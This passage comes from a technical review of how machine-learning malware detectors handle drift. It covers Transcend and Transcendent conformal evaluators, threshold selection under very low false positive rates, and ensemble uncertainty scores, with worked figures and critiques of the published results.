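The thesis's second example is BotFinder, which assigns network traffic to families of bots. It recognised 89% of the samples from the Banbra family, but many of them also had high p-values for another family, Bifrose. Jordaney predicted that such a result would not hold if the data changed. After he added five new families, recall for Banbra dropped to 31%. However, BotFinder labelled none of the 98 Banbra samples as Bifrose and assigned 39 of them to Hupigon, one of the new families. The overlap with Bifrose therefore did not cause the errors. The task was also harder because BotFinder now had to choose among ten families instead of five.

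### One threshold for each class

Transcend has separate credibility thresholds for benign and malware labels. It accepts a label if its credibility reaches the threshold for the predicted class. Separate thresholds make sense because typical credibility can differ between the classes, as it did for Drebin.

The original method finds the thresholds by grid search on labelled training data:

1. Choose a grid of values for each threshold. With steps of 0.01 from 0 to 1, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs.
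2. For each pair, compute the share of accepted labels that are correct (ω) and the share of all labels accepted (δ).
3. Fix one of the two shares and choose the pair that maximises the other.

A team that wants 99% of accepted labels to be correct would choose the pair of thresholds that meets this target with the most acceptances. A team that can only investigate a tenth of its files would fix δ at 90% and maximise ω. The p-values took a lot of computation because the original evaluator had to retrain the classifier for every training example.

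The search measures ω on old data and gives no guarantee for new files. The coverage guarantee of prediction sets does not apply to the accepted labels, and drift is only part of the reason. When the detector labels a malicious file benign, Transcend checks only the benign p-value, but the conformal guarantee concerns the p-value of the true label, malware. A malicious file that resembles benign ones can have a high benign p-value, and the guarantee does not limit how often this happens, even when all files are exchangeable.

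Under exchangeability, a credibility threshold limits how many correct labels are rejected. With a benign threshold of 0.05, for example, the rule rejects at most about 5% of the benign files that the detector has labelled correctly. CP-Reject instead limits the number of wrong labels among those it accepts.

### Android apps from two collections

For the main test, Jordaney trained the Drebin detector on Drebin's 123,435 benign and 5,560 malicious apps. After removing duplicates, he drew 9,000 apps at random from Marvin, half of them malicious. Marvin covers 2010 to 2014, so the two collections overlap in time. The threshold search maximised F1 on the calibration data, while requiring an F1 of at least 0.99 and acceptance of at least 76% of labels.

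| App and label | All | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, labelled benign | 4,498 | 4,257 | 241 |
| Benign, labelled malware (false positive) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Malicious, labelled malware | 1,610 | 1,610 | 0 |
| Malicious, labelled benign (false negative) | 2,890 | 504 | 2,386 |
| All apps | 9,000 | 6,373 | 2,627 |

Without rejection, the detector found only 36% of the malicious apps. Transcend rejected 2,386 of the 2,890 it had missed, and the error rate fell from 32% across all labels to 8% among the accepted ones. Recall among accepted labels rose to 76%. (Jordaney also reports a rise in malware precision from 0.61 to 0.89, but those figures belong to the benign labels. Malware precision was 99.9% both times.)

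All the rejected apps were labeled benign, so in this test the rule was in effect a stricter standard for calling an app benign. It worked because most of the missed apps were closer to the boundary than benign apps usually are. The other 504 missed apps were far enough on the benign side to pass.

Without the guarantee, the rule also missed both calibration targets. It accepted 71% of labels, against a target of at least 76%, and malware F1 among the accepted labels was 86%, against a target of 99%.

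The test used an even split of malicious and benign apps, which makes the rejections look more accurate than they would be in practice. In the test, 91% of them were justified. Jordaney cites estimates that between 6% and 18.8% of Android apps are malicious. At the same rejection rates for each class, 9,000 benign and 1,000 malicious apps would produce 482 rejected benign apps and 530 rejected malicious ones, so only about half of the rejections would catch an error.

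Jordaney then added the rejected apps, with their true labels, to the training data and tested the new model on another 9,000 Marvin apps. Recall reached 94% without rejection, while false positives rose from 2 to 87. Labelling the 2,627 rejected apps would take about 33 working days at 80 samples a day, an estimate that Barbero and colleagues cite for an average company.

### P-values or probabilities

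The usual argument for p-values is that both can be low at once, unlike the two class probabilities. Jordaney tested this on the same 9,000 apps, using probabilities from Platt scaling. For each kind of score he took thresholds from its distribution among correct predictions, such as the first quartile, which a quarter of those predictions fall below. His published rates convert into these counts for the first quartile:

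| Outcome | Thresholds on p-values | Thresholds on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct malware labels accepted | 1,610 | 346 |
| False negatives accepted | 170 | 174 |
| Correct benign labels accepted | 2,914 | 3,003 |
| False positives accepted | 2 | 0 |
| Labels rejected | 4,304 | 5,477 |

The p-value thresholds look much better, since the probability thresholds rejected 1,264 correct detections. Jordaney concludes that p-values always detect drift better than probabilities, and that Transcend rejected only wrong predictions when it used first-quartile p-value thresholds. The counts contradict the second claim, because 1,584 of the 4,304 rejected labels were correct benign ones.

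The first claim is also doubtful. Platt scaling converts distance from the boundary into a probability, and both this probability and the p-value of the predicted class rise with distance. If both come from the same fitted model, they rank the apps assigned to one class in the same order, so every p-value threshold has an equivalent probability threshold. The results fit this explanation. For benign labels, the two rules accepted nearly the same number of apps. For malware labels, the median p-value threshold accepted 346 correct detections, the same number as the first-quartile probability threshold.

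The difference therefore came from where the quartile rule placed the malware threshold. If a developer had kept the probability threshold for benign labels and accepted every malware label, the rule would have accepted all 1,610 detections, 174 false negatives instead of 170, and 89 more correct benign labels than the p-value rule.

P-values have the practical advantage of a common scale. For any classifier or class, a credibility of 0.02 means that about 2% of the known examples of the class fit it at least as badly as the new file. The evaluator can also use raw scores from algorithms such as BotFinder that do not output probabilities.

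### A malware family missing from the training data

The second case study used Windows malware from a public contest organised by Microsoft. With eight families in the training data, the classifier, built from decision trees, had recognised at least 99% of each. Jordaney then trained it on seven families and tested it on Tracur, the eighth. The classifier had no label for Tracur, so every answer was wrong. It assigned 358 samples to Vundo, 140 to one version of Kelihos, 6 to another version and 5 to Lollipop. (These add up to 509, although the collection lists 751 Tracur samples.)

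Some of the wrong labels had probabilities above 0.5, but the p-values for all seven families were close to zero. The nonconformity score was the negative of the classifier's probability for a family, so the p-values depended only on those probabilities and the known examples. The p-values were low because the classifier gives true members of a family very high probabilities. If only 5 of the 475 known Vundo samples had a probability of 0.6 or less, a Tracur sample with a probability of 0.6 for Vundo would have a p-value of about 0.01, although a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would accept the Vundo label.

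Samples from each of the seven known families had a high p-value only for their own family, which suggests that a threshold could separate them from Tracur. Jordaney showed the distributions but did not report how many known samples such a threshold would also reject. An entirely new family is also easier to detect than a gradual change within a known one.

### Did the test measure drift or a change of collection?

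Barbero and colleagues criticised the Android test for simulating drift by joining two collections, Drebin and Marvin. These differ in age, but also in who gathered the apps and how, so a rule that rejects unfamiliar apps may be reacting to the change of source as much as to the evolution of malware.

To compare the size of the change, they computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the features of training and test malware:

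$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit. From Drebin to Marvin it was 696.66. In Barbero and colleagues' own dataset of Android apps from 2014 to 2018, all drawn from a single repository, the average divergence between the training period and each test period was 189.55. They conclude that the drift in the 2017 evaluation was much larger than natural drift and so easier to detect. The two figures do not show how much easier, because the divergence measures differences in features, not the difficulty of finding wrong labels.

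The objection applies only partly to *Prescience*. Its training and test malware also came from different sources, but all 17 quarters of test malware came from one antivirus company, so a change of source cannot explain why the signals followed recall from quarter to quarter.

The Android test also does not show whether Transcend can give an early warning. Jordaney and colleagues say it can identify an ageing model well before its performance starts to degrade. But the test, as the thesis reports it, moved the detector straight from one collection of apps to another, and the detector was already missing 64% of malicious apps when the alarm went off. Only a test that follows one model month by month could show whether credibility falls before recall does.

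## 2021: choosing thresholds when almost no false positives are allowed

After Jordaney retrained his Android detector on the apps that Transcend had rejected, the detector labelled 87 of about 4,500 benign apps as malware, a false positive rate of 1.9%. An antivirus product with that rate would block about one legitimate program in 50. Developers of such products therefore first decide what share of benign files they are willing to block, then choose the malware score threshold that catches the most malware within that limit.

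### Why one false alarm in 1,000 can be too many

*Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) puts the highest tolerable false positive rate for deployed products at 1 in 1,000, and the preferred rate at 1 in 100,000 or less. It cites an estimate that benign files outnumber malicious ones on a network by 80 to 1. At that ratio, a detector with 90% recall raises 80 false alarms for every 90 malicious files it catches if its false positive rate is 1%, and 8 if the rate is 0.1%.

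If a product runs on a million computers and each one meets 100 new benign files a month, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 results in 100,000 wrongly blocked files every month. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 results in 1,000.

Independent testers also put pressure on vendors to avoid false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) allows a product up to ten false alarms on the tester's clean files without lowering its score. Nobody has a complete collection of legitimate software, so AV-Comparatives uses these counts to compare products, not to estimate how many false alarms each one raises worldwide.

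### Reading a cut-off off the validation curve

A ROC curve plots recall, which this literature usually calls the true positive rate, against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. To find the cut-off for a target rate, a developer needs only the benign validation files:

1. Score the benign validation files and sort them from the highest malware score to the lowest.
2. Multiply their number by the target rate. With 100,000 files and a target of 1 in 1,000, the result is 100.
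3. Place the cut-off between the 100th and the 101st score, which leaves 100 benign files above it.
4. Apply this fixed cut-off to the test files. Report the recall together with the false positive rate on those files, known as the realised rate.

The same steps can set a rejection threshold, for example one that rejects at most 5% of correct labels. Thresholds can also serve other goals, such as maximising F1 under a limit on rejections, as in the successor to Transcend.

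Label-conditional conformal prediction gives almost the same cut-off. Suppose the nonconformity score for the benign label is the malware probability, and there are 100,000 benign calibration files. At a significance level of 1 in 1,000, the conformal rule rejects the benign label for a new file only if at most 99 calibration files score at least as high. The ROC reading allows 100, because it does not count the new file itself. This difference matters at 1 in 100,000, where the ROC reading allows one benign file above the cut-off and the conformal rule allows none. The smallest possible p-value is 1/100,001, and a single calibration file scoring as high as the new file would raise it to 2/100,001, which is above the significance level.

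### Thresholds taken from the test set

Nguyen and colleagues objected that in all the earlier malware detection work they knew of, researchers had either skipped this procedure or not explained how they chose the cut-off. Researchers usually drew the ROC curve of the test set, picked the cut-off that gave the desired false positive rate on those files, and reported the recall there. A company cannot do this in practice because it does not yet have labels for next month's files. Choosing the cut-off this way also guarantees that it meets the target on the test set, so the experiment cannot show whether the detector would have met it in use.

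Recall under the two procedures differed by more than 30% in relative terms for some models and false positive rates, and the gap generally grew as the rate fell. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the size of the difference without its direction, so their plots do not show that earlier papers always overstated recall. They object only to using single points on the test curve, and the whole curve remains a fair way to compare how well models rank files.

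*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) had already given the general warning that calibrating thresholds on test data can produce over-optimistic results.

Some later work still chooses thresholds on test data despite this criticism. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides 3.2 million recent files with a training set and a test set but no separate validation set. The main result for its benchmark model, 94.48% recall at a 1% false positive rate, comes from the test curve. A user of the collection could instead choose the threshold on the last few of its 52 training weeks, after holding them out of training.

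The same practice occurs in intrusion detection. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, inspected the released code of nine systems that detect intrusions from records of activity on a computer, and found that four used test labels to select a model or a threshold.

### How many benign files a threshold needs

With 100,000 benign validation files, the threshold for a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 depends on the 100 highest-scoring files. Counts of rare events vary by roughly their square root, so another sample of the same size could easily have 90 or 110 files above that threshold, a relative error of about 10%. At 1 in 10,000 the threshold depends on 10 files and the error is about 32%, and at 1 in 100,000 it depends on a single file.

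If the developer sets the cut-off at the highest of the 100,000 benign scores, the expected false positive rate is 1/100,001, which is also the smallest possible conformal p-value. But the true rate varies between validation sets, with a standard deviation about equal to its mean. It has a 37% chance of exceeding 1 in 100,000, a 14% chance of exceeding 2 in 100,000, and a 5% chance of exceeding 3 in 100,000.

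Moon and colleagues point out that for detectors with such a cut-off, the size of the validation set determines the false positive rate, regardless of the rate the developer wanted. When they shrank the validation data for one intrusion detector, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores stayed the same.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on malware, using the Windows files that Harang and Rudd (2020) published in *SOREL-20M*. The collection has 2.5 million validation files, 1,533,579 of them benign, and 4.2 million test files, 2,834,441 of them benign. With all the validation files, the neural network had the lowest error of the models they plotted, which they attributed partly to the size of the collection. When they shrank the validation set by several orders of magnitude and kept the test set the same, the errors in recall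 grew. The curves also became shorter, because a small validation set has no threshold for the lowest false positive rates.

The number of benign files above each cut-off explains both effects. These figures follow from the size of the validation set:

| Share of validation files kept | Target 1 in 1,000 | Target 1 in 10,000 | Target 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,534 | 153 | 15 |
| One tenth | 153 | 15 | 1 or 2 |
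| One hundredth | 15 | 1 or 2 | none |
| One thousandth | 1 or 2 | none | none |

Even with the full set, the relative error is about 26% at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Nguyen and colleagues suggest basing a cut-off on 1,000 false positives. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, that takes a million files and keeps the error near 3%. They also distrust any reported recall if the number of test files times the target false-positive rate is below 100. By that standard, their own results at 1 in 100,000 are doubtful, because their 4.2 million test files give a product of only 42.

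The same arithmetic applies to *SEED* (2026), a newer paper on drift that compares detectors over a sequence of tasks at fixed false positive rates as low as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a task with fewer than 10,000 benign files produces less than one false positive on average.

Even with plenty of files, a cut-off that exactly meets its target false positive rate on validation data has a true rate above the target about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* by simulating 1,000 data sets and choosing a cut-off on each for a false positive rate of at most 5%. Only about half of the cut-offs had a true rate within that limit.

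Their remedy is to leave fewer benign files above the cut-off. If $m$ of $n$ benign validation files lie above it, the probability that the true rate exceeds the target α is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n}{i} α^i (1-α)^{n-i}.$$

The developer picks the largest $m$ that keeps this sum at or below a tolerance δ. For 100,000 files, a target of 1 in 1,000 and δ = 5%, the rule leaves 83 files above the cut-off instead of 100. If the sum exceeds δ even at $m = 0$, the validation set is too small for the target. The minimum size is $\ln δ / \ln(1-α)$, or about 3,000 benign files for 1 in 1,000 and about 300,000 for 1 in 100,000. Conformal prediction can work with 99,999 files at the stricter target because its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, whereas the guarantee from Tong and colleagues holds for 95% of them. Both assume that new benign files come from the same distribution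 as the validation files.

Wrong labels also do more damage as the target false positive rate falls. Joyce and colleagues label a file benign if none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal detects it 30 or more days after it first appeared. They also collected 6,315 malicious files that all of these products missed at first. If one such file stayed undetected, entered a validation set of 100,000 files as benign and received the highest score, it alone would set the cut-off for a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

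### Recall at the realised rate

For the main test, Nguyen and colleagues used five neural networks and five LightGBM models that Harang and Rudd had released with their data. LightGBM models add up the outputs of many decision trees. Within each group, the models differ only in their random seed, and an ensemble averages their five scores. Nguyen and colleagues chose each threshold to aim for 0.9 times the target false positive rate, to leave a margin for differences between validation and test files.

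| Target rate | Tree ensemble: realised rate | Tree ensemble: recall | Network ensemble: realised rate | Network ensemble: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.175% | 80.6% | 0.866% | 97.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.149% | 52.6% | 0.097% | 94.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.0043% | 23.0% | 0.0089% | 90.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.0004% | 9.9% | 0.0004% | 80.2% |

Averaging five networks trained with different random seeds raised accuracy only from 98.56% to 98.81%, but at a realised false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 it raised recall from 69% for a typical single network to 80%. A gain this large from changing only the seed was surprising, because earlier researchers had usually built ensembles from very different models, which are too slow for many antivirus products.

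In the strictest test, the network ensemble raised 12 false alarms on 2.8 million benign files and missed about 269,000 of 1.36 million malicious ones. A product that uses only this cut-off would let all the missed files run. With a rejection rule, it could hold back some of the files below the cut-off for analysis, if a score can pick out those likely to be malicious.

Chance explains some of the gaps between target and realised rates. With the margin, the cut-off for 1 in 100,000 was expected to let through about 26 false positives and let through 12, but it was determined by only about 14 validation files. Chance cannot easily explain the tree ensemble's result at 0.1%, where the cut-off was determined by about 1,380 validation files and produced 4,232 false positives instead of the expected 2,550 or so. The validation files first appeared between 29 November 2018 and 12 January 2019,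 and the test files in the three months after that. The benign files had probably changed between the two periods.

More validation data of the same age would not solve this. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) set a cut-off for a 0.1% false positive rate on the BODMAS collection, but the actual rate was 0.35% in one later month and 0.62% in another. The AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, barely changed over the same period, so the model still ranked files almost as well as before, but its cut-off was now too low. Recent benign files would be enough to correct it, although someone would first have to confirm that they are benign.

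To compare models that miss their targets by different amounts, Nguyen and colleagues subtract a penalty from recall:

$$C = \text{recall} - \frac{\max(\text{realised rate} - \text{target rate},\, 0)}{\text{target rate}}.$$

A recall of 90% at an actual false positive rate of 0.11% scores 0.8 if the target was 0.1%, but −9.1 if it was 0.01%. The tree ensemble's 52.6% recall at the 0.1% target scores only 0.03. Penalising overshoot makes sense when the limit is hard, but at a target of 1 in 100,000 the penalty largely reflects chance, because a threshold that rests on 15 files can easily overshoot by a quarter, which lowers the score by 0.25.

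### Entropy scores from an ensemble

The average score of an ensemble hides whether its members agreed. Entropy can bring this back. For a malware probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p),$$

which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. For an ensemble of $T$ members with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$ and average $\bar p$, there are three scores:

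- the entropy of the expected prediction, $H(\bar p)$, measures the total uncertainty;
- the expected entropy, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$, is the average entropy of the members, and measures how unsure each one is by itself;
- knowledge uncertainty is the total minus the expected entropy, and measures how much the members disagree.

Nguyen and colleagues call the expected entropy aleatoric uncertainty, meaning noise in the data that more examples would not remove. They call knowledge uncertainty epistemic because it comes from a lack of similar training data.

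| Members' malware probabilities | Entropy of expected prediction | Expected entropy | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half 0.05, half 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| All 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

An ensemble whose members all output 0.5 has the same average prediction as one split evenly between 0.05 and 0.95, so a threshold on the average treats them alike. A threshold on the entropy of the average prediction does too, because it only rejects averages in a band around 0.5, like Chow's rule with equal error costs. Knowledge uncertainty separates the two ensembles because it is high only when members disagree. When all members output 0.5, they have learned that similar files can belong to either class, which calls for ambiguity rejection. Confident predictions of opposite labels probably mean that the training data had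 too few similar files, which is closer to novelty.

If every ensemble member gives a malicious file a score of 0.01, all three uncertainty scores are low and no threshold on them will reject the file. This is a risk when the members share a design and training data and differ only in their random seed.

Nguyen and colleagues first used the scores to adjust the malware score itself:

$$\hat y_{adj} = \hat y + α_1 \cdot (\text{knowledge uncertainty}) + α_2 \cdot (\text{expected entropy}).$$

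Here $\hat y$ is the ensemble's average score. With a negative coefficient, a file on which the members disagree needs a higher average before the detector labels it malware. Two other versions use exponentials or separate coefficients for high and low scores. The researchers tuned the coefficients one at a time on validation data to maximise recall at the target false positive rate.

The gains were mostly small, far smaller than those from averaging the five networks. For the tree ensemble at the 0.1% target, the exponential version lowered the actual false positive rate from 0.149% to 0.097% and raised recall slightly, from 52.6% to 53.4%. For the network ensemble at the 1 in 100,000 target, the best version raised recall from 80.2% to 80.5%, but with 15 false positives instead of 12, so it may have used a slightly more lenient cut-off. Across all models and targets, the three versions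 beat the plain threshold with p-values of 0.01 to 0.025.

### Flagging errors and new families

Analysts can also use the scores to choose which files to look at. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on EMBER2018, whose 200,000 test files are all newer than its training files. They used 16 LightGBM models and two models with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model. The two were MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and a simple logistic regression on short byte sequences. If dropout stays on when a model labels a file, each of 16 passes gives a slightly different answer, and the passes can serve as ensemble members.

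For all three, uncertainty was mostly high for wrong predictions and mostly low for correct ones. The researchers conclude that analysts should start with the most uncertain files.

Only 363 of the test files belonged to malware families that were missing from the training data. The LightGBM ensemble and MalConv gave most of these files high uncertainty and most files from known families low uncertainty. The logistic regression mostly did not show this pattern, probably because the outputs of such a simple model can't vary much between passes.

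These results compare distributions but do not include a threshold or a count of the files analysts would have to examine. If a threshold flagged 80% of the files from new families and 10% of all other files, for example, analysts would get about 20,250 files, of which only 290 (1.4%) would come from a new family. Many of the rest might be errors worth finding, but the plots do not show how many. Later researchers used ensemble scores in a conformal evaluator and counted the rejections.

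New families remain difficult to detect. Joyce and colleagues tested their detector on 2,709 test files from 75 unseen families, together with all the benign test files. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90, compared with about 0.997 on the full test set. Part of the drop comes from the higher share of benign files, which outnumbered malicious ones 112 to 1 in this test but equalled them in number in the full test set.

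### Android detectors under dataset shift

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, tested uncertainty scores on data unlike the training data. They built 24 Android detectors by combining four neural networks with six ways of producing probabilities. One network used Drebin's features, one combined five kinds of features, and the other two read long sequences of instructions or system calls. The six methods were:

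- no change to the network;
- temperature scaling, which rescales the network's output on validation data;
- dropout left on at prediction time;
- variational Bayesian inference, which learns a distribution for each weight and draws new weights for every prediction;
- an average of ten networks;
- a weighted average of ten networks.

On a random split of the Drebin collection, each of the 24 detectors classified at least 98% of apps correctly. Their false positive rates ranged from 0.11% to 1.67%, so none met the limit of 0.1%.

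Li and colleagues then applied the detectors to 12,383 malicious and 340 benign apps from another source, VirusShare. Accuracy fell to between 53% and 83%. Variational inference raised the accuracy of the network with Drebin's features from 64% to 83%, while a plain average of ten networks lowered it to 62%. The published accuracies imply that variational inference raised recall from about 63% to 82% and left the false positive rate at about 8%. With only 340 benign apps, the test could not measure a false positive rate near 1 in 1,000.

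They rejected every prediction whose entropy was above a threshold and measured accuracy on the rest. The unmodified networks gave many apps an entropy of zero, so moving the threshold hardly changed the networks' accuracy. Averaging ten networks helped three of the four designs, especially among apps with an entropy below 0.3 bits, meaning a malware probability below about 0.05 or above about 0.95. For the network with Drebin's features, variational inference and dropout worked much better than averaging. No method was best for every network, so a developer would have to compare the methods on labelled data.

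Li and colleagues measured the effect of change over time by training the detectors on apps from 2014 and testing them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on benign and malicious apps, dropped sharply, and the most robust detector reached only about 80%. Most detectors still gave most apps a low entropy, so their predictions remained confident as errors increased.

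After rejection, the most robust detector's accuracy was very good, but not its balanced accuracy. Its low-entropy predictions were mostly right on benign apps and wrong on malicious ones, and this improved only when the threshold accepted nearly every app. Accuracy was high despite these errors because about 90% of the apps in this collection are benign. Li and colleagues conclude that their calibrated detectors cannot cope effectively with change over time, although they consider variational inference promising.

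Uncertainty scores failed completely against some deliberately altered malware. Li and colleagues changed 1,100 malicious apps so that they kept working but looked different to a detector. One kind of alteration made two of the four networks classify every app as benign with almost total confidence with all six methods, so a rejection threshold would not have helped. The other two networks, which use different features, still caught most of the altered apps. The researchers consider measuring uncertainty on such samples an open problem.

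## 2020 to 2022: Transcendent makes the evaluator affordable and formalises the threshold search

Transcend's evaluator had to retrain the classifier once for every training example, which made it too slow for large collections. Barbero and colleagues designed three evaluators that need less computation and replaced the exhaustive threshold search with a random search. They posted their paper in 2020 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. Their framework, Transcendent, included the first public code for any version of Transcend. Pendlebury's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments*, gives the same algorithms.

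### One retraining for every training example

The original method, the transductive conformal evaluator, computes each training example's credibility as in the alpha assessment, with a classifier trained on all the other examples. It then chooses the thresholds from these values, retrains the classifier on the whole training set, and uses that model on new files.

The name comes from transductive conformal prediction, another term for full conformal prediction. But full conformal prediction retrains the classifier for every new file, while the evaluator retrains it only once for each training file.

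With $n$ training examples, the method needs about $n$ fits, and each fit takes time roughly proportional to $n$, so the total time grows roughly with $n^2$. Barbero and colleagues took about ten CPU minutes to fit the Drebin classifier on their Android data. They estimated 1.9 CPU years for a full run, or about 100,000 fits. Split across 64 processor cores, the run would still take about 11 days, and the team would have to repeat it after every model update.

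Another weakness of the printed algorithm is that its last stage compares new files with training files the final model has already fitted, whereas the calibration models were not trained on the examples they evaluated. The rule will therefore tend to reject more files in deployment than the calibration suggests, by an amount that depends on how closely the model fits its training data.

### Three cheaper evaluators

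The approximate transductive evaluator removes examples in batches:

1. Split the training set at random into $k$ folds of equal size.
2. Hold out one fold, train on the others, and compute the credibility of the labels that this model gives to the held-out files.
3. Repeat for each fold, so that every training example has a credibility.
4. Pool these values and choose one set of thresholds.
5. Train on the whole training set and use this model on new files.

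This works if leaving out a whole fold moves the decision boundary about as much as leaving out a single example. The assumption is safer for stable models, such as linear ones, than for models that change a lot with their training data. Using more folds makes the assumption more accurate, and with $k = n$ the method is the same as the original. In step 2, the paper's text compares the held-out files with the other folds, but its printed algorithm compares them with files in their own fold.

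The inductive evaluator adapts split conformal prediction:

1. Split the training set once, into a proper training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the classifier on the proper training set only.
3. Label the calibration files and compute their credibility by comparing them with calibration files of the predicted class.
4. Choose the thresholds, then use the same model, calibration scores and thresholds on new files.

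It trains one model but wastes data, since the calibration files do not help to train the model and the other files do not help to calibrate it. The result also depends on the split, which may be lucky or unlucky. (The printed algorithm refits the classifier on the calibration set for every calibration file. This contradicts the paper's description and is probably a mistake.)

The cross-conformal evaluator uses every file for both purposes:

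1. Split the training set into $k$ folds.
2. For each fold, train a model on the other folds and calibrate it on this one. This gives $k$ models, each with its own calibration scores and thresholds.
3. Give a new file to all $k$ models. Each one labels the file and accepts or rejects its own label.
4. Accept the prediction if more than half of the models accept it.

In effect, it runs $k$ inductive evaluators and combines their decisions by vote. They can run in parallel, but a deployed system must store $k$ models and run all of them on every new file. An operator can also change the size of the majority required at any time without recalibrating. Requiring more votes leads to more rejections, including of correct labels. When Barbero and colleagues required all ten models to agree on Android apps, the evaluator eventually rejected everything.

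The voting rule leaves two cases unclear. The algorithm calls for an odd number of folds, but the paper used ten, so a vote can tie at five. A tied prediction is rejected according to the text but accepted by the printed algorithm. The algorithm also counts acceptances without checking that the models accepted the same label. If three models accept "malware" and three accept "benign", it counts six acceptances for a file that has no agreed label. Counting the votes for each label separately would avoid the second problem.

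### What the cheaper evaluators sacrifice

Here $p$ is the share of the training set used to fit each model, 0.9 with ten folds.

| Evaluator | Model fits with ten folds | Complexity | CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transductive | one per example, plus one | $O(n^2)$ | 1.9 years (estimate) |
| Approximate transductive | 11 | $O(n/(1-p))$ | 46.1 hours |
| Inductive | 1 | $O(pn)$ | 11.5 hours |
| Cross-conformal | 10 | $O(pn/(1-p))$ | 36.6 hours |

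The paper's table lists 36.6 hours for the cross-conformal evaluator, but its text gives 35.6. The evaluator's models ran in parallel, so it finished as quickly as the inductive evaluator.

Fitting models took up only a small part of these running times. At ten minutes each, 11 fits take less than two hours, and the inductive evaluator needs only one fit. Most of the time probably went into comparing scores and searching for thresholds, which may be why the cross-conformal evaluator took only about three times as long as the inductive one, although it trained ten times as many models.

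Barbero and colleagues checked whether the shortcuts harm the results by running all four evaluators on a random tenth of their Windows training data, the most the transductive evaluator could handle. They tested on seven later months and summarised the monthly F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Among accepted labels, the transductive evaluator and its approximation both scored 0.97, the inductive evaluator 0.94 and the cross-conformal evaluator 1.00. The cross-conformal evaluator was the only one that rejected malware its models had detected correctly. Without rejection, the inductive evaluator's classifier scored 0.45, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for the others, because it had less training data. The test used one small sample and the summary leaves out acceptance rates, so it supports the claim that the shortcuts do little harm but is not enough to rank them.

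The cross-conformal evaluator has less theoretical support than the inductive one. It borrows from a method that Vovk (2012), in *Cross-conformal predictors*, described as a hybrid of split conformal prediction and cross-validation and tested in experiments, without proving it valid. Vovk (2020), in *Cross-conformal e-prediction*, still called its validity an empirical fact that can fail. The method in effect averages the p-values from the folds. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the fact that such an average must be doubled to guarantee a valid p-value. An average of 0.05 or less can therefore occur up to 10% of the time when the label is true.

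The evaluator counts votes instead of averaging p-values, but the same factor applies. Suppose that each model rejects the true label of a new file with probability at most τ, as it would with standard p-values, exchangeable files and a threshold τ fixed in advance. On average, at most $τk$ of the $k$ models then reject the label. A majority vote fails only if at least $k/2$ of them reject it, and by Markov's inequality the probability of that is at most

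$$\frac{τk}{k/2} = 2τ.$$

With τ = 5%, the vote could therefore reject up to 10% of labels that all the models got right. Models trained on mostly the same files tend to agree, so the real figure is probably closer to 5%. Drift invalidates this calculation for every evaluator.

Barbero and colleagues recommend the inductive evaluator for teams with few resources or daily model updates, and the cross-conformal evaluator for teams that can handle the extra computation. They advise against the approximate transductive evaluator because its assumption may not hold for every model.

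### Choosing a nonconformity score

All these evaluators work with any classifier, but they need a score that suits it. These are the main options in the paper:

| Classifier | Nonconformity score of the predicted label |
|---|---|
| Linear support-vector machine | minus the distance from the boundary |
| Random forest | share of trees that vote against the label |
| Boosted decision trees | malware probability if the label is benign, minus the malware probability if it is malware |
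| Neural network | minus the output probability of the label |
| Nearest neighbours | share of the nearest known files that belong to the other class |
| Nearest centroid | distance from the average of the class |

For a neural network there is also a more elaborate option, which trains a support-vector machine on the outputs of the last hidden layer and uses the probability from that machine. (The paper describes the boosted-tree score as the probability of the predicted class, negated for malware. This makes sense only if the trees output a malware probability, as the table assumes.)

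A p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so two scores give identical p-values if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Suppose four calibration files lie 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 units from the boundary, and a new file lies 1.5 units from it. Two of the four are at least as close, so the p-value is 2/4. Squaring the distances, or converting them to probabilities with an increasing function, leaves the same two files closer, so the p-value is still 2/4.

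For this reason, Barbero and colleagues consider the distance formula much less important than what the distance is measured from, such as a boundary, a class average or a set of neighbours. Rounding can still matter, because if a neural network outputs a probability of exactly 1.0 for thousands of files, each of them raises the p-value of a new file that ties with them.

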